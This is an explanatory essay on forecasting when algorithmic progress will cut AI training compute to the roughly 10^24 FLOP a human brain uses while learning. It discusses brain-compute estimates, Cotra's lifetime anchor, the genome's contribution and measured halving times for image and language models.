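# Extrapolating Measured Algorithmic Progress to the Learning Efficiency of the Human Brain

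## The question and the quantities it compares

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. New model designs, better training recipes and better data all contribute to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects estimates of the fall, puts it at several-fold a year, with wide error bars. The human brain is an obvious point of comparison because it also learns, and if we treat its activity as computation, we can estimate how much it performs between birth and adulthood. We could then extend the trend to forecast when the computation needed to train a model will fall to the human figure.

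The argument needs three numbers. A person learns with roughly B operations. A machine of comparable ability needs C operations with present methods, and that requirement halves every H months. After t months the machine therefore needs C × 2^(−t/H) operations. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the wait until the two meet:

t = H × log₂(C/B)

The logarithm is the number of times C must halve to reach B. If C is 1,024 times B, it must halve ten times, because 2^10 is 1,024. At eight months per halving, that takes 80 months.

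Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper on how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over AI research, makes nearly the same bare comparison. Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations and assume 10^28 for training a system that could replace human AI researchers. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 halvings, which takes about 106 months, a little under nine years, with H at eight months. They call their comparison "a very toy calculation" and let the gap range from a factor of a hundred to a million. For "comparable ability", they assume that the finished system, once it runs, gets as much research done per operation as a human expert's brain does.

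Because C/B is inside the logarithm, a tenfold error in either B or C changes the answer by 3.3 halvings, however large the gap. H multiplies the logarithm, so an error in H changes the whole wait in proportion.

The formula estimates when algorithmic progress alone will reduce the training requirement for human-level ability to a fixed target of B operations. A developer who can afford far more than B operations can train such a machine earlier, as soon as the requirement falls to what their budget covers. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI, estimates that earlier date by letting developers' budgets grow while the requirement falls.

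### Operations, training runs and scaling laws

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is "a computer multiplying or adding two numbers together", as host Daniel Filan put it in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024). Adding up a column of 1,000 numbers takes 999 FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate, so a chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^18 FLOP. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also rates, so they have to be multiplied by the length of a childhood before they can be compared with the total FLOP of a training run.

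Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). 10^26 FLOP is about 300 times GPT-3's total, or two and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

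Developers spend this compute in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers train it further, for instance on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best-known published halving time for language models covers only pretraining.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links the size of a training run to the performance that comes out. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one of this shape:

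L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to data. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the last term, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase. Returns diminish predictably, so researchers can convert between compute and performance. They need that conversion to estimate how much extra compute would give the same improvement as a better algorithm.

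### Putting a number on a better algorithm

The usual way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and measure how much compute is needed to reach it. Ho and colleagues call one algorithm two times better than another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI had earlier applied the idea to image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a network that set the standard in 2012. By 2019, EfficientNet reached that accuracy with 44 times less training compute.

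One can also ask the question from the other side: how much extra compute would the old method need to keep up with the new one? The answer is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues set out the calculation in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), originally for improvements that developers add after pretraining:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance without the improvement.
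2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the larger compute C′ at which the old method would reach that higher performance.

The gain is C′ divided by C. If a model trained using a new technique with C = 10^24 FLOP matches an old-style model trained with C′ = 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5.

Under this definition, the gain can vary with the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write it as a function f(C), where C is the compute the old method uses and C/f(C) is the compute the new method needs to match it. A single published multiplier is the value of f at one chosen C. The simple formula for t ignores this variation and treats every halving as the same, whatever the scale.

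Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement by multiplying training compute by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference date or method. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP this year, with methods three times as efficient as last year's, has 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute in last year's terms. Like an inflation-adjusted price, the figure is meaningful only relative to its reference point.

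Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not fit these definitions well. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT for about 3 per cent of its training compute. That would usually count as a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but this calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Distillation also does not let a developer who has never trained a larger model reach a higher level of ability with the same budget, as an ordinary gain in efficiency would.

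### From a halving time to a yearly factor

Researchers report the speed of algorithmic progress in several units, including halving times and yearly factors. If the requirement halves every H months, it falls each year by a factor of 2^(12/H), which is about 2.8 for a halving time of 8 months and about 1.7 for 16 months. Conversely, a yearly factor of F corresponds to a halving time of 12/log₂(F) months.

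| Halving time | Halvings per year | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 0.75 | 1.7× | 0.23 | 53 months |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8× | 0.45 | 27 months |
| 4 months | 3 | 8× | 0.90 | 13 months |
| 2 months | 6 | 64× | 1.8 | 7 months |

The bottom row is close to the estimate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gives its result in three units, as 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 60 a year, and a halving time of two months. Economists tend to prefer natural logarithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) states rates in log points per year, which are halvings per year multiplied by 0.693, so a halving time of 8.4 months becomes 0.99.

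Differences that look small in these units compound into very different forecasts. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's report to its assumption that efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when later data suggested 200 per cent. Those rates correspond to halving times of roughly 32 months and 7.6 months, so the same gap takes about four times as long to close at the slower rate. The rate is still uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, or halving times from about seven and a half months down to two.

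*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives two rates that measure different things. The compute needed to train a model to AlexNet-level accuracy halved every 16 months, while the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, or about one halving every three months. The second rate concerns the cost of using a finished model, and prices also reflect hardware and competition, so only the AlexNet figure belongs in the formula as a candidate for H.

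### Computation and data are separate budgets

A learner can be economical with computation and wasteful with data, or the reverse. GPT-3 shows the difference. Its 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute is less than the 10^24 FLOP that researchers usually assign to a human lifetime of learning. Its 300 billion tokens are another matter: Cotra reckons that a person reading at normal speed would need about 100 lifetimes to get through them. GPT-3 stayed within the human budget on one count and overran it a hundredfold on the other. (It also fell well short of an educated adult, so it matched human efficiency on neither.)

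Compute efficiency measures how few FLOP a learner needs to reach a given performance. Data efficiency, which many papers call sample efficiency, measures how few examples it needs. The two overlap because, by the rule of thumb above, a model of fixed size that needs half the tokens also needs half the compute. But a developer can also save compute by training a smaller model on the same amount of text. And a developer short of data can train on the same text many times, which uses more compute to learn more from each page.

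The published halving times behind the argument count FLOP, so they measure compute efficiency. Hernandez and Brown list sample efficiency as a different measure, which matters most where data are scarce, and Ho and colleagues point to separate work that tracks it in game-playing and robot-control programs. A machine could therefore reach B on schedule and still need a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading to do so.

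### Four premises

The formula gives a date for any values of B, C and H, but the date is meaningful only if four further claims hold.

1. The human budget is known. There must be a defensible way of turning the activity of a brain into FLOP, and the answer must be good to within a few orders of magnitude. One also has to decide what counts as learning. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime figure charges nothing for it.

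2. Someone has measured the rate correctly. H should capture what better methods achieve at a fixed level of performance. Several other things can pass for such a gain in the data, among them larger training runs, knowledge borrowed from a bigger model through distillation, and models that developers have tuned to the very benchmark that serves as the yardstick.

3. The rate carries over to human-level ability. Researchers measure halving times on tasks that machines can already do, such as sorting photographs or predicting text. Tadepalli, writing about automated research, separates efficiency, meaning more output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, meaning the share of tasks it can perform at all. Halving times are rates of the first kind of improvement. The argument applies them to a level of ability that the older measurements did not reach. Cotra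 saw a particular difficulty here: until someone has trained a model of the relevant ability, researchers cannot work directly on making it cheaper, and any fall in its cost has to come by way of proxies.

4. No floor lies above the brain's level. Some floor must exist, since no algorithm will get the performance of a top expert out of a pocket calculator, as Davidson and Houlden remark. The premise is that the floor sits at or below B, and that progress does not slow to a crawl on the way down. If the halvings gave out after ten, the requirement would stick at about a thousandth of C, and for any gap wider than that the formula would give a date for a meeting that never takes place.

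## How much computation a human lifetime of learning takes

To estimate the human budget, B, a forecaster needs the brain's rate of computation and the time a person spends growing up and learning. The time is easy to estimate, but the rate is harder because a brain does not add and multiply numbers the way a chip does, and no instrument can count its FLOP.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task the human brain can. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. A builder can work out a number of bricks that would do the work of the steel, but this doesn't reveal the smallest number that would do, and no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge. Likewise, the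 brain estimates are amounts of computing power that would probably suffice, and a more efficient program might need less.

### Counting spikes

A neuron that fires sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. Each synapse has a weight, which determines how much an arriving spike pushes the next neuron towards or away from firing. Carlsmith counts these arrivals and assigns a number of FLOP to each.

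1. Synapses. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so 10^14 to 10^15 in all.
2. Spikes. An average synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second across the brain.
3. FLOP per arrival. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving cell, which is one addition. Carlsmith takes 100 FLOP as the upper figure, to leave room for effects such as the way a synapse's response rises and fades over time.

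The low end is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s and the high end is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. Earlier writers often assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second, so their totals were higher. The brain's energy use is evidence against that rate. According to one calculation that Carlsmith relies on, an average of even 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

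A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires, and the computation this takes depends on how much biological detail it includes. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron for each simulated millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the currents through a cell's membrane, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thinks it is more detailed than necessary.

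Learning matters most for a lifetime budget, and Carlsmith calls it one of his largest uncertainties. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain changes its synapses. Artificial networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. This step takes about as much computation as running the network. Simple biological rules, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps three to five FLOP per update. Based on such evidence, he includes learning in the same range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

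He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10 per cent. Other methods give some support. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's work and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10^14 calculations a second. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second.

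The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers plausible estimates, but the true figure could fall outside it. One team trained an artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. When Carlsmith wrote, researchers also could not check the simple models against a complete working simulation of a nervous system. They had had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

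### From a rate to a lifetime

Cotra, whose work draws on Carlsmith's, allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an intelligent person to go from infancy to peak productivity. The product is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

Counting only the first 18 years of life would give 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a reduction of less than half, which hardly matters when the brain's rate of computation is uncertain by four orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range for that rate implies a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The largest recent training runs have probably passed the top of that range, so the open question is how much ability a machine can gain from a human lifetime's worth of computation.

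### Cotra's lifetime anchor

In her 2020 report, Cotra set out six hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of that year. One of them, the lifetime anchor, is that the requirement resembles the computation a child's brain performs on the way to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP. She centred her estimate about a thousand times higher, near 10^27 FLOP, with a long tail beyond that, and she admits that this factor was somewhat arbitrary.

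Part of her reasoning was that existing systems need a great deal of experience to learn. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, had trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of play and was nowhere near transformative. She also expected a bigger model to take more computation for each second of training and to need more seconds of training. A machine ten times as large as the brain would therefore take about a hundred times as much computation to train as one the size of the brain.

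Cotra also considered a brief survey by Paul Christiano, then an adviser to the project, which found that human artefacts typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Training a mind seemed to Cotra more like manufacturing something than running it. Finally, babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn.

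The engineering comparison is the weakest of these. Cotra's general estimate of how far machines lag behind the brain drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Scott Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Using the estimate also risks counting the same handicap twice, because Carlsmith's figure is already a count of operations on a computer.

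The factor of a thousand applies to C, the machine's requirement with 2020 methods, and leaves B at 10^24. With Cotra's median, the lifetime anchor therefore implies a gap of ten halvings as of 2020.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, largely because it implied that transformative AI would be implausibly cheap. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if a few thousand times that sum could buy a system that transformed the economy, some rich company would probably have bought one already, or at least made a great deal of money from a partial success. She therefore cut the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. These changes removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's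 probability, far more than any other hypothesis lost.

Her inference was reasonable for the methods of 2020, but it has no bearing on B, because no company could have profited from a learning algorithm that nobody had yet found. The low weight also barely changed her final forecast. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that a version that keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized model learning tasks of hours to days gives nearly the same dates.

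### Evolution's share of the training

The figure of 10^24 FLOP counts only computation after birth, so it leaves out the genome's contribution, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks is the larger one. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that animals are born with highly structured brain wiring that lets them learn fast. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without being taught. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth.

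On this view, childhood resembles the last stage of a training run, which takes the least computation. The lifetime figure leaves out the earlier stages, much as the figure for DistilBERT leaves out the training of BERT. The omitted computation could be very large. Cotra multiplies the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at any moment and by 10^4 FLOP/s per animal, about the rate for a tiny worm's nervous system. The total is 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 human lifetimes. She expects that engineers could do the same job with much less computation, because ecology, not efficiency, set the size of those populations and survival is a noisy test of ability.

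How much error comes from leaving evolution out of B depends on what the genome supplies. Researchers run many experiments to find a good design for a model, but the measured halving times count only the computation used to train the resulting model. If the genome supplies something like a design, then leaving evolution out of B treats people and machines alike. But if it supplies something like trained weights, a machine that starts from random weights has more to learn than a baby does, and the computation it needs may never fall as low as 10^24.

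**The genome is too small to hold a trained brain.** *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the human genome about 3.2 billion base pairs and the brain some 100 trillion synapses. Each base pair is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which makes the whole genome about 800 megabytes. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that listing every connection in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take at least 10^15 bits. That is five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome contains, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at six or more. Even GPT-3, at two bytes a parameter, would take up more than 400 genomes. Mice have a genome of essentially the same size as ours, so a larger store of inherited data cannot explain the difference between us and them.

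This rules out a baby inheriting a finished set of weights, but a small genome can still hold a good deal of ability in compressed form. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with a network of about 600,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. They trained it briefly, fitted a second network of only about 2,000 parameters to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. The small network stood in for the genome. Without further training, a large network built from it classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing and about 98 per cent after ordinary training. When they raised the compression from 322-fold to 1,038-fold, accuracy was 79 per cent.

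Similarly, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated from a very compact code did as well on two test tasks as networks trained directly. These are small problems, and the compression in the digit experiment is far below the brain's factor of 100,000 or more. But the results show that we can't tell how much a genome contributes just by counting its bits.

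A small file can also take a lot of computation to find. Carlsmith, making a different point, mentions RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that took some 900 years of processor time to split into its two prime factors, which fit in about a hundred bytes. Similarly, the 800 megabytes of the genome could be the result of a search that took a very large amount of computation.

**The genome may encode a way of learning more than it encodes knowledge.** *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* describes the genome as specifying a developmental process that builds a brain able to learn from experience. Zador himself describes inborn structure as scaffolding for learning. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the capacity to make maps is innate, but the content of each map depends on where the animal is. Similarly, people have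 a region of cortex that specialises in faces, but they must learn which faces belong to whom. If evolution mainly provided a way of learning, its computation went into finding a learning algorithm. Researchers would then have the same task, and 10^24 FLOP would be a fair target for the computation their algorithm uses to learn.

The digit and photograph experiments give this reply only limited support. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained their compressed networks further on photographs, the networks started with a higher score than randomly initialised ones but improved at the same rate. A network whose starting weights came from digits was even slightly slower than a fresh one at learning to recognise clothing, although some of what the team compressed from photographs did help with house numbers. But the team had selected its small networks for initial performance, not for learning speed,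 so we can't infer from the result what evolution could do by selecting for both.

If the brain's efficiency comes from its learning algorithm, researchers still have to find one as good, and Cotra doubted that a search could do so cheaply. She imagined training as many parameters as there are bytes in a mammal's genome until a model the size of a mouse's brain could pick up new skills, such as games, within an hour or less. She estimated that this would have cost about $2.25 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had managed it despite various attempts, which she took as substantial evidence that the search is harder than the size of the genome suggests. She thought a machine might make up for its lack of inborn expectations about faces and objects with a fixed amount of extra learning at the start, which would matter less in longer training runs.

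Adding some of evolution's computation to B would make the formula's date earlier, because the requirement would have less far to fall. But the date would no longer describe a machine that learns with as little computation as a child. If B stays at 10^24, the date still describes such a machine, and the objection about evolution becomes a reason to doubt that the requirement can fall that far.

### What the budget buys

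The estimate of 10^24 FLOP is for one adult. Carlsmith says explicitly that his rate need not be enough for a "superbrain" that matches the best human at every task simultaneously. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people can discuss contract law, organic chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages, which no single person can do. Some of the gap between C and B therefore comes from this breadth. The gap might be smaller for a developer who needed a model to know only one profession and one or two languages. Breadth also explains part of the excess that Cotra saw in GPT-3's training data.

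It matters less which adult the budget describes. Human brains differ in size by a factor of two at most, so a leading physicist's brain does about as much computation in 32 years as anyone else's, and B hardly changes with the level of ability a forecaster chooses. But C may change a great deal, because training a machine to a leading physicist's level may take far more computation than training one to an average adult's.

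People also get a great deal that the budget does not charge for. A student learns calculus in a year or so from a teacher and a textbook, and the textbook condenses centuries of other people's thinking. A child who had to rediscover it all would need far more than one lifetime. Machines get the same subsidy, because the text they train on is the product of human brains. A million authors at 10^24 FLOP each come to 10^30 FLOP, and nobody adds that to a model's training compute. The comparison is roughly fair if both learners inherit the culture free of charge, although a child also has adults who notice its mistakes and choose what to teach next. (How much information a child takes in is a separate matter, which belongs with data efficiency.)

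### How far B alone moves the answer

Take Davidson and Houlden's assumption that C is 10^28 FLOP and a halving time of eight months. Letting only the brain's rate vary across Carlsmith's range gives these waits:

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime budget B (FLOP) | Gap, C/B | Halvings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 100 | 6.6 | 4.4 years |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 8.9 years |
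| 10^13 | 10^22 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 13.3 years |

The gap ranges from a factor of a hundred to a million, the same range that Davidson and Houlden allowed for all their uncertainty about it. Closing the largest gap would take 13.3 more halvings than closing the smallest. That is nearly nine years if each halving takes eight months, a little over two years if it takes two months, and nearly 18 years if it takes 16 months.

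If matching the brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, which is above the range, a lifetime would come to 10^30 FLOP, a hundred times more than Davidson and Houlden's machine needs. The formula would then give a negative wait, meaning that the machine already learns with less computation than a person. Carlsmith puts the chance that the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than one in ten. But his central figure is a rate that would probably be enough, so the smallest sufficient rate could well be lower. Each tenfold reduction in B adds 27 months to the wait, assuming an eight-month halving time.

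## Halving times measured for image classification and language modelling, 2012 to 2023

The formula for the wait also needs a halving time, H. The best-known values come from three studies, published between 2020 and 2024, that cover about a decade of work on image classification and language modelling. Researchers can measure H by training older and newer models to the same level of performance and counting the FLOP each one uses. They can also collect published results from many teams and fit a scaling law in which the same compute achieves more each year.

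### Training old and new networks to AlexNet's accuracy

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. A network's top-5 accuracy on it is the share of unseen photographs for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took AlexNet's 79.1 per cent as their finishing line. Their procedure has three steps:

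1. Take open-source versions of AlexNet and 15 later networks.
2. Train each one on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs with nearly the same settings, and count the epochs (full passes through the photographs) until it matches AlexNet.
3. Multiply the epochs by the number of photographs and by the FLOP that each photograph takes.

AlexNet needs about 0.77 billion FLOP to classify one photograph. Training on that photograph takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, so its total was

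90 × 1.28 million × 3 × 0.77 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needs 0.39 billion FLOP per image and matched AlexNet's accuracy after four epochs of training. Its training took 6 × 10^15 FLOP in total, 44 times less than AlexNet's. That is about five and a half halvings over seven years, or one every 15 to 16 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

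The table shows the networks that held the record in turn, with dates from OpenAI's summary of the work.

| Network | Year | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
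| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet used more compute per epoch than AlexNet but needed so few epochs that it used less compute in total. Hernandez and Brown describe the fall in epochs as a gain in data efficiency, but only in the limited sense that later models needed fewer passes over the same data. EfficientNet was trained on each photograph fewer times, but still on all 1.28 million of them.

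Counting FLOP leaves out savings from cheaper chips or fuller use of them, which can be large. In DawnBench, a contest for cheap and fast training, the price of training a model to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the FLOP needed for that accuracy fell only about tenfold in four years, which they convert to a halving time of 17 months.

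Small decisions about training affect the result. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If its designers had stopped at 62, the reduction would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 17 months. The schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also matters. With the standard schedule, many networks passed AlexNet's score at exactly epoch 31, when the rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which often improved measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. This favoured the newer networks, but there was a reason for it. Their designers had tuned them for their own final accuracy, so AlexNet was the only network that had been tuned for the score used as the target.

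### Translation and games

For other tasks, Hernandez and Brown used other teams' compute totals instead of training models themselves. Seq2Seq, a translation model from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The first transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total and matched Seq2Seq's score about 20 per cent of the way through training, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18), or about 61.

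| Task | Systems compared | Reduction in compute | Time between them | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq and Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT and Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a team video game | OpenAI Five and its rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

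These halving times are much shorter than the 16 months for images, but each comes from a single pair of systems. In Go and Dota 2, the second system was also a research group's refinement of its own recent work. OpenAI Five had trained for ten months while the makers of Dota 2 changed the game's balance about every two weeks, so it used some of its compute to adapt to changes that the rerun never faced. Hernandez and Brown say that the rates for games belong to "a different regime" from those for images and translation.

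They also chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which researchers agreed progress had been large, so tasks where progress had stalled could not appear in the table. They expected similar rates on other such tasks, but thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks.

### Gains that come before the first success

The method starts its count when a system first reaches the target, so it leaves out the progress that made that first success possible. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, and Hernandez and Brown did not estimate how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. As an example of such progress, they suggest that simply scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. They think new abilities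 might account for a further hundredfold gain in efficiency, or more, so the 44-fold figure may seriously underestimate progress in image classification. They also suggest that efficiency at a task may often improve faster before any system has managed the task than afterwards.

Cotra expected the opposite, but the disagreement is partly about what to measure. Hernandez and Brown compare a real system with a hypothetical one, an old method scaled up far beyond what anyone would pay for, while Cotra asks how quickly researchers progress toward a goal they cannot yet test.

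The forecasting formula also depends on a hypothetical system, because nobody can observe C until someone trains a human-level machine. A halving time of 16 months describes how fast the compute needed for a known ability falls, which may be a poor guide to how fast C falls before anyone has trained such a machine. Hernandez and Brown point out that comparisons with a scaled-up old method can also give numbers so large that they mean little.

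### Fitting a formula to published image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used results that other researchers had already published. They gathered more than a hundred image classifiers, estimated the compute behind each from its paper, and recorded its top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its single best guess was right. They then fitted a formula for accuracy P, which, apart from random noise, is

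P = σ(K) × σ(M)

K = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × ln(compute)

M = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × ln(photographs)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. K measures how well supplied a model is with compute, and M how well supplied it is with data. Because the formula multiplies K and M, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

A year of progress raises K by a₂, and doubling the compute raises it by a₃ × ln 2. Better algorithms therefore halve the compute needed for a given K every a₃ × ln 2 / a₂ years. The fitted values were 0.159 for a₂ and 0.154 for a₃, which gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on which models were included. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.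 The compute requirement falls about tenfold a year at the fast end of that interval and by a factor of 1.4 a year at the slow end.

Estimated progress in the use of data was much slower. The central estimate is that the number of photographs needed halves about every two years, but the interval includes no improvement and even a decline in efficiency. So over this period, researchers clearly learned to train image classifiers with less compute, but it is unclear whether they also learned to train them with fewer photographs.

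In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI's summary of the study, Erdil and Besiroglu call their result consistent with the 16 months measured from AlexNet, which lies well inside their interval. They suggest that their central estimate is a good deal shorter because AlexNet's accuracy is a low target and because Hernandez and Brown's method does not count the speedup chips get from better software libraries. The second reason is less convincing, because a faster library lets a chip perform more FLOP per second without reducing the FLOP that training takes. Faster libraries could affect the estimate only where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred a model's compute from its training time and an assumed level of chip use.

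The estimated halving time depends on the target accuracy. It was 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60 per cent, 6.7 months for 80 per cent and 5.4 months for 84 per cent, but only 0.67 months for 88 per cent, which was close to the best anyone had achieved. An older network may need an enormous amount of compute to reach the highest accuracies, so almost all the improvement there looks algorithmic. It can reach lower accuracies with a modest increase in compute, so the improvement attributed to newer algorithms is smaller.

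### A scaling law with a time term

Ho and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers, with test results on two sets of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and on an older text collection, Penn Treebank. For 231 of the models, they had the date, number of parameters, training data size and pretraining loss that the formula requires. They used at most three models from each paper in the main fit, and left out models that relied on distillation.

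They started from the scaling law that links loss to the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, and replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

L = E + a/N_eff^α + b/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year in which the model appeared and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates n and d measure how fast better methods let models get more out of each parameter and each token. For instance, if d were 0.69, a model would do as well as one from a year earlier trained on twice as much text. The main fit sets E to zero because the data could not determine its value, and a version that included E gave a similar result.

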